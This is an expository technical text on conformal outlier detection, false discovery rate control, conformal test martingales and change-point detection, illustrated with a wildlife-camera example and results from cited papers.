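With n = 100 and α = 0.05, the operator flags a photograph when p ≤ 5/101, meaning its score exceeds the fifth-highest reference score. The realized false-alarm rate is the share of all normal photographs that score above this threshold. If there are no ties, the share of normal photographs that score above a randomly chosen one is uniform between 0 and 1. The realized rate is therefore the fifth smallest of 100 independent uniform numbers, which has a Beta(5, 96) distribution. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the general distribution, Beta(ℓ, n + 1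 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

Beta(5, 96) has a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. About 44% of reference samples give a rate above 5%, 10% give one above 7.8%, and 2.4% give one above 10%. A high rate persists until the operator replaces the reference sample. The standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by √(nα), so reducing it to a tenth of the mean takes 2,000 reference photographs at α = 5% and 10,000 at α = 1%.

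The Beta distribution can also be used to correct a single threshold. Suppose the operator wants to be 90% sure that his own false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If he flags only photographs that score above the second-highest reference score, his rate has a Beta(2, 99) distribution, which exceeds 5% for only 3.7% of reference samples. Using the third-highest score would not be enough, because the rate would then exceed 5% for 11.8% of reference samples. The stricter threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%, with a corresponding loss of power.

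Bates and colleagues extend this to all thresholds at once. They find numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers is at most bᵢ for every i. Replacing a p-value of i/(n + 1) by bᵢ then gives p-values that are valid for at least a fraction 1 − δ of reference samples. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, their version based on Simes' inequality raises 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to 0.0046. They designed it to keep the small p-values small, since these determine what gets flagged when there are many inputs. They also offer an approximation for large n, and a version tuned by simulation, which keeps the exact guarantee and is tighter for larger p-values.

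### The false discovery rate

Rare anomalies cause the same problem as rare shifts: with 1,000 normal photographs and 20 anomalies, testing each at the 5% level gives about 50 false alarms and at most 20 true ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, where the share counts as zero if nothing is flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep it at or below a target q:

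1. Sort the p-values of the m inputs from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

A p-value cutoff of t flags at most about mt normal inputs. If t = kq/m and k inputs are flagged, at most about kq of them are false alarms, a share of q.

The original proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values share a reference sample. If that sample contains unusually high scores, every p-value in the batch rises. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal inputs is 1/(n + 2). They also prove a stronger property called positive regression dependence, which means that the higher the p-value of one normal input, the more likely the other p-values are to be high. Benjamini and Yekutieli had already proved that the procedure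 works under this property. Roughly, this is because a low p-value for a normal photograph tends to come with low p-values for others. False alarms therefore tend to occur when the procedure flags many photographs, so each one makes up a smaller share of the total. The FDR is at most q times the proportion of normal inputs, and this too is an average over reference samples.

Other ways of combining p-values are more sensitive to the correlations between them. Fisher's test checks whether a batch contains any anomaly by summing −2 log p over the inputs. The small correlations accumulate in this sum and inflate its variance. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with three times as many inputs as reference points, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% in large samples. For the worst tenth of reference samples, the rate is above 71%.

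### 99 reference points and 1,000 inputs

A conformal p-value computed from n reference points cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), however strange the input. With 99 reference points, the minimum is 0.01. When testing 1,000 inputs at a 10% false discovery rate target, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for flagging k inputs is k/10,000. This cutoff reaches 0.01 only when k = 100, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 100.

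Suppose 50 of the 1,000 photographs are odd enough to score higher than every reference point. About 1% of the other 950, nine or ten photographs, will also do so by chance. About 60 photographs then have a p-value of 0.01, which is too few for the procedure to flag any. With 999 reference points, the minimum p-value is 0.001 and ten photographs at that value are enough for the procedure to flag them, so the operator would find all 50. He would need 9,999 reference points to flag a single anomaly among 1,000 photographs.

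Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, turn this into a check that an operator can run before collecting new data. They divide the smallest attainable p-value by rq/m, and if the result exceeds 1, the procedure cannot flag exactly r inputs. Splitting the 1,000 photographs into 100 batches of ten avoids the problem, since a single p-value of 0.01 is then low enough to flag an input, but the FDR bound applies to each batch separately. If none of the batches contain anomalies, every alarm is false, and about ten of the 100 batches will produce at least one.

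### Measured error rates and power

Bates and colleagues tested both kinds of p-value on seven standard tabular datasets. Their detector was an isolation forest, which gives high scores to points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. They ranked each test point against up to 2,000 reference points, and a tenth of the points in each test set were anomalies. They targeted a 20% FDR and used Storey's refinement, which estimates the proportion of normal inputs and raises the cutoff to match. The corrected p-values use δ = 0.1. The columns headed "unlucky" give the 90th percentile of the FDR over training and reference samples.

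| Dataset | Standard: FDR | Unlucky | Power | Corrected: FDR | Unlucky | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |

The correction reduces power very little when anomalies stand out clearly, as in the shuttle data, but removes most of it when they do not. On the ALOI dataset, the isolation forest found practically no anomalies with either kind of p-value, yet the average FDR stayed below 3%. A low FDR therefore does not show that a detector works. In 2026 Hennhöfer and colleagues ran their software on the shuttle data with 1,000 reference points and the same target. This single demonstration run had a false share of 18% and a power of 99%, which agrees with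 the earlier figures.

### Weighted p-values under covariate shift

Suppose the reference sample contains 80 photographs taken during the day and 20 taken at night, but in winter half of the new photographs are taken at night. Night photographs are grainier and score higher, so the standard p-values flag too many of them. The operator wants to know which photographs are unusual for their time of day.

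Weighted conformal p-values correct for the mix. Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, which measures how much more common the covariate x is among new normal inputs than in the reference sample. Each reference point then counts in proportion to its ratio:

p(x) = (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over reference points with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over all reference points).

The proof changes only slightly. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ideal weight of an observation is the probability that it is the new one, given the values of all n + 1 observations but not their order. Without a shift, these probabilities are all 1/(n + 1), and the formula reduces to the standard one.

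In the example, a day photograph has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a night photograph 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the reference weights add up to 100. Suppose four reference photographs, all from the night, score at least as high as a new night photograph. The operator would flag the new photograph based on its standard p-value of 5/101, just under 0.05, but not based on its weighted p-value of 12.5/102.5 ≈ 0.12.

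The ratio is rarely known, so it is usually estimated by training a classifier to distinguish the n reference points from the m new ones, as in a classifier two-sample test. If the classifier gives x a probability c(x) of being new, the estimated ratio is c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × n/m. Hennhöfer and Preisach also clip the ratios at their 5th and 95th percentiles to limit extreme values. A classifier trained on whole photographs can learn to recognise the anomalies in the new batch and give them high ratios, which raise their p-values and make them harder to detect. Using only the time of day as a covariate avoids this.

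Errors in the ratio weaken the guarantee. If every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the numerator of the p-value can be too small by a factor γ and the denominator too large by the same factor. The false-alarm rate at level α is then at most γ²α. With γ = 1.5, a 5% rate can rise to about 11%. Weighting does not help where the reference sample has no data. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis predictor deployed on patients much older than those in its data. Their monitor, a conformal martingale, raises an alarm in this case instead of adapting.

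Even when the weights are correct, there may be too little data. The example has 100 reference photographs, but the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is only 64, and the smallest possible p-value for a night photograph is 2.5/102.5, or 2.4%. If a rare kind of photograph had a weight of 25, its p-value could not fall below 25/125 = 0.2. A randomized version multiplies the new point's own weight in the numerator by a uniform random number, so the p-value of the strangest such photograph would be uniform between 0 and 0.2. At the 5% level, the operator would then flag it with probability one quarter, depending only on the random number. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose smoothing the weighted scores into a continuous curve, which removes the lower limit and the randomness but gives up the exact guarantee.

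### Weights and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, therefore introduced weighted conformalized selection, which sets each input's threshold using a separate set of auxiliary p-values. When the weights are correct, this method controls the FDR exactly. They left open whether applying Benjamini–Hochberg directly to the weighted p-values also controls the FDR, although it did in all their experiments.

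Lim (2026) proves in *Almost Controlled* that it does not. His main counterexample is the problem of selecting units whose unknown outcome exceeds a threshold. It has 80 reference points, eight test units and a target FDR of 10%, and the largest weight is 137 times the smallest. He computed the FDR in exact arithmetic and got 11.4%. In his second counterexample, every input is normal, but the FDR exceeds its 80% target by only about 0.02 percentage points.

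Lim also bounds how far the FDR can exceed its target. If B is the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight, the relative excess is at most of order √(Bm/(nq)) when that quantity is small. For n = 10,000 reference points, m = 100 inputs, B = 4 and a target of q = 10%, the explicit formula guarantees only that the FDR is below 43%. Lim's rule of thumb, a relative excess of at most 0.17 √(Bm/(nq)), gives a limit of 11.1%. The rule is unproven, but it covers the worst cases that his computer searches found with B at most a tenth of n. With moderate weights and many reference points, the plain procedure probably exceeds its target only slightly. An operator who needs a guarantee can use weighted conformalized selection.

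### Contaminated reference samples

So far the reference sample has contained only normal inputs, but few archives are that clean. Suppose 30 of 1,000 archived photographs are anomalies that nobody noticed, and all 30 score higher than every normal photograph. At α = 1%, the operator flags a new photograph only if it scores above the tenth-highest reference score, which belongs to one of the 30. He will have no false alarms, but he will miss every anomaly that outscores fewer than 21 of the archived ones.

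Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that this is the typical direction of the error. With n₀ normal points and n₁ anomalies in the reference sample, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the archived anomalies that score at or below the threshold. A good detector makes F small, so the rate falls below α. If the archived anomalies all have low scores, F = 1 and the bound rises to α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), which with 3% contamination is only 1.03α. However, this assumes that the normal points are still a random sample. An intruder who replaced the ten highest-scoring normal photographs out of 1,000 with dull ones would roughly double the false-alarm rate at α = 1%.

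Cleaning the reference sample can do the same damage. Bashari and colleagues compared several remedies on six image problems in which the normal inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs and the anomalies came from other collections, such as house numbers or textures. The detector used features from a pretrained network. They contaminated both its training data and the reference sample. "Trimming" removes as many of the highest-scoring reference points as there are anomalies. "Label and trim" has a person inspect the 50 highest-scoring points and removes only the confirmed anomalies. Each entry gives the false-alarm rate at a 1% target, then the power relative to doing nothing, averaged over 100 random splits.

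| Method | 1% contaminated | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8%, 1.00 | 0.5%, 1.00 | 0.4%, 1.00 |
| Trimming | 1.7%, 1.66 | 2.7%, 2.79 | 3.6%, 4.16 |
| Label and trim | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.52 | 0.8%, 1.79 |
| Remove all anomalies (ideal) | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.55 | 0.9%, 1.96 |

Trimming seems powerful only because it removes normal photographs with high scores along with the anomalies, which breaks the error bound. Labelling 50 points recovers most of the power lost to contamination. If the same 50 labels are used instead to build a small, clean reference sample, a test at the 1% level can never reject, because with at most 50 reference points the smallest possible p-value is about 2%.

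## Monitoring a stream by betting against the null

The wildlife operator runs a new test every morning, so his chance of at least one false alarm grows each day. If nothing changes and the daily results are independent, a 5% test raises at least one false alarm within 30 days with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, and a false alarm within a year is practically certain. Pooling the new photographs and repeating the test as they accumulate also raises the false-alarm rate. For the usual test of a normal mean, testing at ten evenly spaced points raises the rate from 5% to about 19%, and with unlimited tests it approaches 100%.

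The operator could divide α = 0.05 among the days. An equal split requires an end date. Without one, he could test day t at the level 0.05 × 6/(π²t²), because these levels add up to 0.05 over all days. But a permutation test with 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so it could never reject from the sixth day on. Evidence would also not carry over from one day to the next, so a mild shift that gives a p-value of 0.1 every day would never set off an alarm. A better approach is to accumulate the evidence as a bettor's wealth.

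### Wealth, e-values and Ville's inequality

A bettor starts with wealth 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each observation, she chooses a payoff that is a nonnegative function of that observation. Under the null hypothesis, the payoff's expected value given everything seen so far must be at most 1. After the observation, her wealth is multiplied by the payoff, so it can fall to zero but never below.

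An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the null is at most 1. Each payoff is an e-value, and so is the bettor's wealth at any fixed time. The wealth process is a test martingale if the expected payoff under the null is exactly 1, and a supermartingale if it may be lower.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, bounds the probability that the wealth W ever becomes large under the null:

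P(W_t ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, or at time T if it has not. Stopping amounts to choosing a payoff of 1 from then on, so her expected final wealth is still at most 1. Her final wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if she reached the target, so its expected value is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the target. That probability is therefore at most α. This is true for every T, so it is also true without a time limit.

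An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor. At a threshold of 100, the bound is 1%. The guarantee is anytime-valid, so it still holds if the operator checks after every photograph, stops whenever he likes or extends the monitoring by a year.

### A conformal test martingale step by step

A conformal test martingale bets on conformal p-values. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the idea in 2003. For each new photograph, the procedure is as follows:

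1. Compute the photograph's anomaly score with a fixed scoring function.
2. Rank it among all the scores so far, which are the n reference scores and the t new ones, including its own. The p-value is (number of higher scores + U × number of equal scores) / (n + t), where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the photograph counts as equal to itself.
3. Calculate the payoff from the p-value, for instance εp^(ε−1) for some ε between 0 and 1.
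4. Multiply the wealth by the payoff, and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α.
5. Keep the new score in the pool for ranking later photographs.

The random number U makes the p-value exactly uniform between 0 and 1 when the data are exchangeable. The expected payoff is then the area under εp^(ε−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1. The p-values are also independent of one another because, given the unordered collection of scores so far, each score is equally likely to be the newest, and the earlier p-values depend only on the order of the rest.

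With ε = ½ the payoff is 1/(2√p). It is 5 at p = 0.01, breaks even at p = 0.25 and halves the wealth at p = 1. Suppose the operator starts with only nine reference photographs, and the next five turn out as follows:

| New photograph | Scores in pool | Higher scores | U | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
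| 3 | 12 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 2.89 | 5.10 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 8.07 |
| 5 | 14 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 28.5 |

Wealth passes 20 at the fifth photograph, and the operator raises the alarm at the 5% level. No single p-value comes close to triggering the alarm alone, since a payoff of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625. A one-off test would have rejected at p = 0.04, but the betting test requires stronger evidence because it lets the operator look at any time.

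The best ε depends on the shift. Setting ε = 0.9 suits weak shifts because the bettor never loses more than 10% on one photograph, although the payoff at p = 0.01 is only 1.4. She can also split her initial wealth among several values of ε, and her total wealth is still a test martingale because it is an average of test martingales.

These payoffs reward only small p-values, but a camera stuck on an empty clearing sends dull photographs with low scores and p-values close to 1. With the payoff 1 + η(p − ½), where η is between −2 and 2, the bettor can bet on either small or large p-values. She can learn η from past p-values, as long as she fixes it before seeing the next one.

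Under the null hypothesis, expected wealth stays at 1 because rare lucky runs offset the losses in typical ones. With ε = ½, the average logarithm of the payoff is ln ½ + ½ ≈ −0.19, so wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per photograph. After 100 normal photographs it is likely to be around 4 × 10⁻⁹, and if a shift then occurs, wealth has to recover from this loss before it can set off an alarm. Restarting strategies, covered in the next section, limit the resulting delay.

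### How shifted data hide a shift

Adding every photograph to the pool keeps the p-values independent, but it weakens the test after a shift. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows this by splitting a new point's rank into a count among points from before the change and a count among points from after it. Suppose that, after 100 normal photographs, every new one scores higher than all the normal ones. The first count is then always zero. The ℓ-th shifted photograph is equally likely to take any place among the ℓ shifted ones, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and ℓ/(100 + ℓ).

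That upper limit is about 0.01 for the first shifted photograph, 0.5 for the hundredth and 0.9 for the nine-hundredth. With ε = ½, the average log payoff becomes negative after about 212 shifted photographs, so wealth then tends to fall even though every new photograph is stranger than anything in the original sample.

A shift this extreme would probably set off the alarm within a few photographs, but the signal from a milder shift may fade before the alarm goes off. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 reference points and 300 further normal points, then 2,000 points whose mean was one standard deviation higher. The expected p-value drops from 0.5 to 0.24 when the shift begins, then climbs as the pool fills with shifted points, reaching about 0.46 by the end. An attacker could exploit this by altering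 the inputs gradually, so that the pool always contains many inputs altered slightly less than the current one.

If a shift is present from the start, the monitor may have no unshifted data to compare it with. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ran conformal martingales on a stream with a harmful shift present from the first observation. The data were exchangeable, so the martingales did not grow. When the shift arrived early in deployment, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of the 50 runs, although it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

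### A fixed reference sample

The obvious remedy, ranking every new photograph against a fixed set of n reference photographs, makes the p-values depend on one another through the shared sample, as in the previous section. A bettor who learns which way that sample is biased can then greatly increase their wealth without any shift.

For a typical reference sample, the average rank of normal photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from ½ by about 1/√(12n), or 0.03 for n = 100. The best bet of the form 1 + η(p − ½) then gains about 1/(2n) in log wealth per photograph, so wealth reaches 20 after roughly 6n photographs, or 600 for n = 100. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, the shortcut exceeded its 5% false-alarm level even with large reference samples. Hennhöfer and colleagues, whose software offers conformal martingales, caution that Ville's bound does not automatically apply to p-values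 from a fixed reference sample.

Shaer and colleagues solve the problem by charging the bettor for the possible error in the reference sample. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, write the payoff of this conditional conformal test martingale as

b(η, p) = 1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε(p)).

Here p is the share of reference scores at or below the new score, so unusually high scores now have p close to 1. The bettor chooses η between −1 and 1, and its sign sets the direction of the bet. The charge depends on ε(p), which is the half-width of a confidence band, not the exponent used earlier. The factor κ = 1/(½ + max ε(p)) keeps the payoff between 0 and 2.

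The band surrounds the distribution function F of normal scores, where F(x) is the probability of a score at or below x. The reference sample gives an estimate of F, namely the share of reference scores at or below x. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, this estimate is within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of F at every x simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043. The charge is then the same for every p, and κ is 1.84. With η = 1, a photograph with p = 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1 + 1.84 × (0.4 − 0.043) = 1.66. One with p = 0.52 multiplies it by 0.96, because its excess over ½ is smaller than the charge.

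Under the null, F(X) is uniform for a new score X (if there are no ties), so its mean is ½. If the band holds, the mean of p is within ε of ½. The expected value of η(p − ½) is then at most |η|ε, and the charge cancels it. The expected payoff is therefore at most 1, so validity follows from Ville's inequality.

The band fails for a reference sample with probability at most δ, and in the worst case every such failure leads to a false alarm. When the band holds, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, so the total probability is at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 9.75% for α = δ = 0.05. An operator who wants a total of 5% can set both to 2.53%, which widens the band to only 0.047 and raises the alarm threshold from 20 to about 40.

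The charge also limits what the monitor can detect. No constant bet can profit unless the shift moves the average rank by more than ε. For normally distributed scores, that means a shift in the mean of at least 0.15 standard deviations with 1,000 reference photographs, or 0.49 with 100. Collecting more reference photographs lowers this limit, but watching the stream for longer does not. This bet cannot detect a change that makes some photographs stranger and others more ordinary but leaves the average rank at ½. Shaer and colleagues prove that the test eventually raises an alarm for a fixed shift above the limit. Standard conformal martingales lack this guarantee in general.

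They compared the two methods on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's output probabilities, which measures the classifier's uncertainty. With 500 or more reference photographs, the conditional martingale had more power at a given time than the standard one. With 100 reference photographs, the band was too wide. For one family of subtle corruptions, the conditional martingale raised no alarm in 9 of 150 runs on a 37,500-image stream, compared with 4 for the standard martingale.

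*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) accounts for the shared sample without a confidence band, by using the exact probability of each possible rank, given the ranks so far. The n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. Under the null, if c of the first t new scores fell into a given gap, the next one falls there with probability (1 + c)/(n + 1 + t). With 99 reference photographs, the probability that the first new photograph scores higher than all of them is 1/100. If three of the first 20 new photographs score that high, the probability rises to 4/120 for the next.

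Betting against these probabilities removes the need for δ. However, each high rank makes further high ranks less surprising, so the bets gain less as a persistent shift continues. Some of this decline is unavoidable because one cannot fully distinguish a shifted stream from an unrepresentative reference sample from ranks alone.

### Adapting to mild covariate shift

All these monitors eventually raise an alarm over many harmless changes, such as a higher share of photographs taken at night. The weighted p-values of the previous section can correct for such a change in the mix, and Prinster and colleagues use them in their monitor, WATCH. It runs two martingales in parallel:

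- The input martingale looks only at the inputs. Its score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so it responds to covariate shift.
- The main martingale looks at inputs and labels. Its score is the size of the model's prediction error, so it also responds to concept shift.

The main martingale begins with equal weights. When the input martingale crosses a set threshold, WATCH starts estimating density ratios with a classifier. It uses these ratios as weights in the main martingale and updates them as data arrive. The null hypothesis is now that labels depend on inputs as before and that the estimated ratios are correct. An alarm from the main martingale can therefore mean a concept shift or a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. Prinster and colleagues diagnose an extreme covariate shift if the input martingale has also risen, and a concept shift if it has stayed low.

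They tested the adaptation on data from a survey of medical expenditure, with a mild covariate shift after the 500th of 3,000 observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, so no alarm was necessary. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted martingale did not. The reweighted prediction intervals also became narrower.

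A second experiment increased the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs. With the mildest corruption and more than half of the images left clean, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. With the strongest corruption and 30% clean images, the weighted martingale raised an alarm too. These curves are averages of only five runs.

Adaptation did not noticeably slow the detection of concept shifts. On three tabular datasets, the weighted martingale needed 116, 190 and 173 observations on average, within three or four observations of the standard martingale's average each time. A sequential test of the error rate needed 537, 603 and 803 at the same false-alarm level of 1%, although that test has to establish harm and not just change.

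Early versions of the WATCH paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct, but a counterexample with three observations shows that they can be dependent. The corrected theorem also requires that a new observation not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. The covariate-shift null satisfies this condition.

The software differs from the theorem in two ways. The density ratios are estimates, so a poor classifier may cause an alarm. To save computation, WATCH also stops adding new points to the pool once adaptation begins, which brings back the dependence that a shared reference sample creates.

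### Monitors that share data with a learning forecaster

Conformal martingales need exchangeable scores, and a forecasting system can violate this even when nothing in the world has changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that forecast the next 96 values of a time series at every step. A frozen general-purpose model made the forecasts, and an adapter, here a Kalman filter, learned to correct them as the true values came in. A conformal martingale, with its initial wealth spread over 19 values of ε, monitored the same errors that the adapter learned from.

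Each forecast is scored against 96 true values, and consecutive forecasts share 95 of them. One unusual value therefore affects 96 scores in a row, so the bettor can win many times from a single chance event. This is the same problem as the wildlife camera's burst of ten frames, but with far more overlap.

Han and colleagues isolated the effect with simulated data in which nothing changed and the forecaster was correct from the start. In one version, each score used 96 fresh noise values. In the other, each score used a 96-value window that moved one step along a single noise series, so it shared 95 values with the previous score. They ran each version 60 times for 20,000 steps. At the 5% level, exchangeable scores should push wealth past 20 in at most 3 of 60 runs on average. Wealth passed 20 in 2 or 3 runs with fresh noise, depending on the random numbers used in the p-values, and in 58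 or 59 runs with reused noise. When the adapter was also learning, reuse raised the count from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55.

The scores in the second version all have the same distribution, but they are not exchangeable. Exchangeable scores would have the same correlation for every pair, whereas here scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours and zero from 96 steps on. Ville's inequality is still correct, but the wealth is no longer a test martingale, because earlier p-values help to predict the next one.

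Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. When the forecaster uses the true distribution, those scores are independent and the 5% bound holds again, but the monitor gets only 1/96 as many scores. When the adapter is learning, spacing reduced the number of crossings but does not restore the guarantee, because the adapter's past errors still influence its later ones.

Learning can break exchangeability even without overlap. In another simulation, the adapter's estimate of the noise level was still converging when monitoring began, so the average score drifted up from 90 to 96. Each new score tended to exceed most earlier ones, and the monitor flagged the adapter's learning as a shift. All 11 variants that learned the noise level from the usual starting point after a short warm-up raised false alarms in all 60 runs. Holding the estimate fixed reduced this to one to three runs, and a longer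 warm-up eliminated the alarms.

On five public series of real data, including electricity use, road traffic and weather, the wealth crossed the threshold in all 180 runs, where exchangeable scores would give at most nine crossings on average. These series may contain real shifts, so some crossings may not be false alarms. Spacing lowered the share of crossings from 63% to 3% when labels arrived immediately, and from 67% to 4% when they arrived late. But the frozen models' own errors also set off the monitor in all 45 runs without an adapter, which points to dependence in the series themselves. Spacing by 96 steps cannot remove longer dependence, such as the weekly cycle in electricity use, which appears at a lag of 168.

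False alarms did damage in these systems because each one triggered a recovery procedure that reset part of the adapter's memory. With immediate labels, forecasts diverged in 60 of 450 runs with the reset and in one run without it. Some of these runs used deliberately corrupted streams. The results come from a single type of adapter and one forecast length, so the rates may be very different for other adapters or forecast lengths.

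Adaptation can also hide a real shift. The adapter adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. A detector built from e-values found the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen model's errors, and in none when it monitored the adapter's. It raised no alarms on the 45 matching streams without the change. An operator who updates a model in use therefore has good reason to keep a frozen copy running and monitor its errors, at intervals long enough that the labels do not overlap.

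## Detecting when a change happened

In the change-point problem, observations come from a distribution P up to an unknown time t₀ and from a different distribution Q afterwards, as when a camera lens fogs after a year of clear photographs. If the alarm comes at time τ > t₀, the detection delay is τ − t₀. Change-point detectors restart their bets so that a bettor does not first have to win back the wealth she lost before the change.

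### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It requires the densities p and q of the two distributions. The log-likelihood ratio ℓₜ = ln(q(xₜ)/p(xₜ)) is positive when observation xₜ is more probable after the change than before it. CUSUM starts at S₀ = 0, follows the recursion

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

and raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h.

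Suppose the anomaly scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 1 when the lens fogs. Then ℓₜ = xₜ − ½. In the following run, the lens fogs after the fourth photograph and the threshold is 4.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| ℓₜ | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
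| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes at the ninth photograph, a delay of five. Without the resets to zero, the sum would have reached only 1.8.

### Average run length and the chance of any false alarm

The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. By a standard approximation, it is about 340 photographs in this example, or less than two days at 200 photographs a day. The average delay before detection is about eight photographs in the worst case, when the sum is at zero as the lens fogs. The run length grows exponentially with the threshold and the delay grows linearly, so raising the threshold to 9.3 extends the average run length to 73,000 photographs, or one year, while the average delay rises only to about 19.

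A monitor with an average run length of one year has about a 63% chance of raising a false alarm within the first year, because the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential. If the monitor runs for long enough, a false alarm is certain.

Ville's inequality gives a stronger guarantee by bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses it to monitor robots. For each new episode, a neural network compares the episode with an old one and guesses which is more recent. Without a shift, it is right half the time. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1.46 after a correct guess and by 0.54 after a wrong one, and raises an alarm when it reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct guesses. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, provided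 that each guess has a 50% chance of being right regardless of how the earlier ones turned out. An operator can ensure this by using each old episode for only one comparison.

### A new bettor at every step

E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced in 2023, extend CUSUM to cases where P and Q are unknown. They need only a valid way to bet against the null hypothesis. At every step, a new bettor joins with wealth 1 and bets on the observations from then on. The detector tracks either the sum of the bettors' wealth or the largest individual wealth, and it raises an alarm when the tracked value reaches a threshold A. If all bettors use the same payoff bₜ at step t, the sum follows the recursion Rₜ = bₜ(Rₜ₋₁ + 1), and the largest wealth follows Mₜ = bₜ max(Mₜ₋₁, 1). When the payoff is the likelihood ratio, the logarithm of Mₜ is the CUSUM statistic.

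The average run length of an e-detector with alarm threshold A is at least A. Under the null hypothesis, no bettor expects to gain, and one unit of new money arrives at each step, so the bettors' total wealth is expected to grow by at most one unit per step. The expected total at the alarm time T is therefore at most the expected value of T. The total is at least A when the alarm comes, so the expected value of T is at least A. A detector that uses the largest wealth instead of the total raises its alarm no earlier, because the largest wealth never exceeds the total, so the bound still holds.

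The new money is also why Ville's inequality does not apply. The total stake grows without limit, so some bettor will eventually get lucky.

### Restarts that share one unit of wealth

In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu and colleagues keep the restarts but divide a single unit of wealth among all the bettors. The bettor who starts at step s receives the share

πₛ = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

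and holds it in cash until then. The shares add up to 1, because consecutive terms cancel. Total wealth therefore starts at 1 and is not expected to grow under the null hypothesis, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. As with the conditional conformal martingale, this assumes that the confidence band around the reference sample holds.

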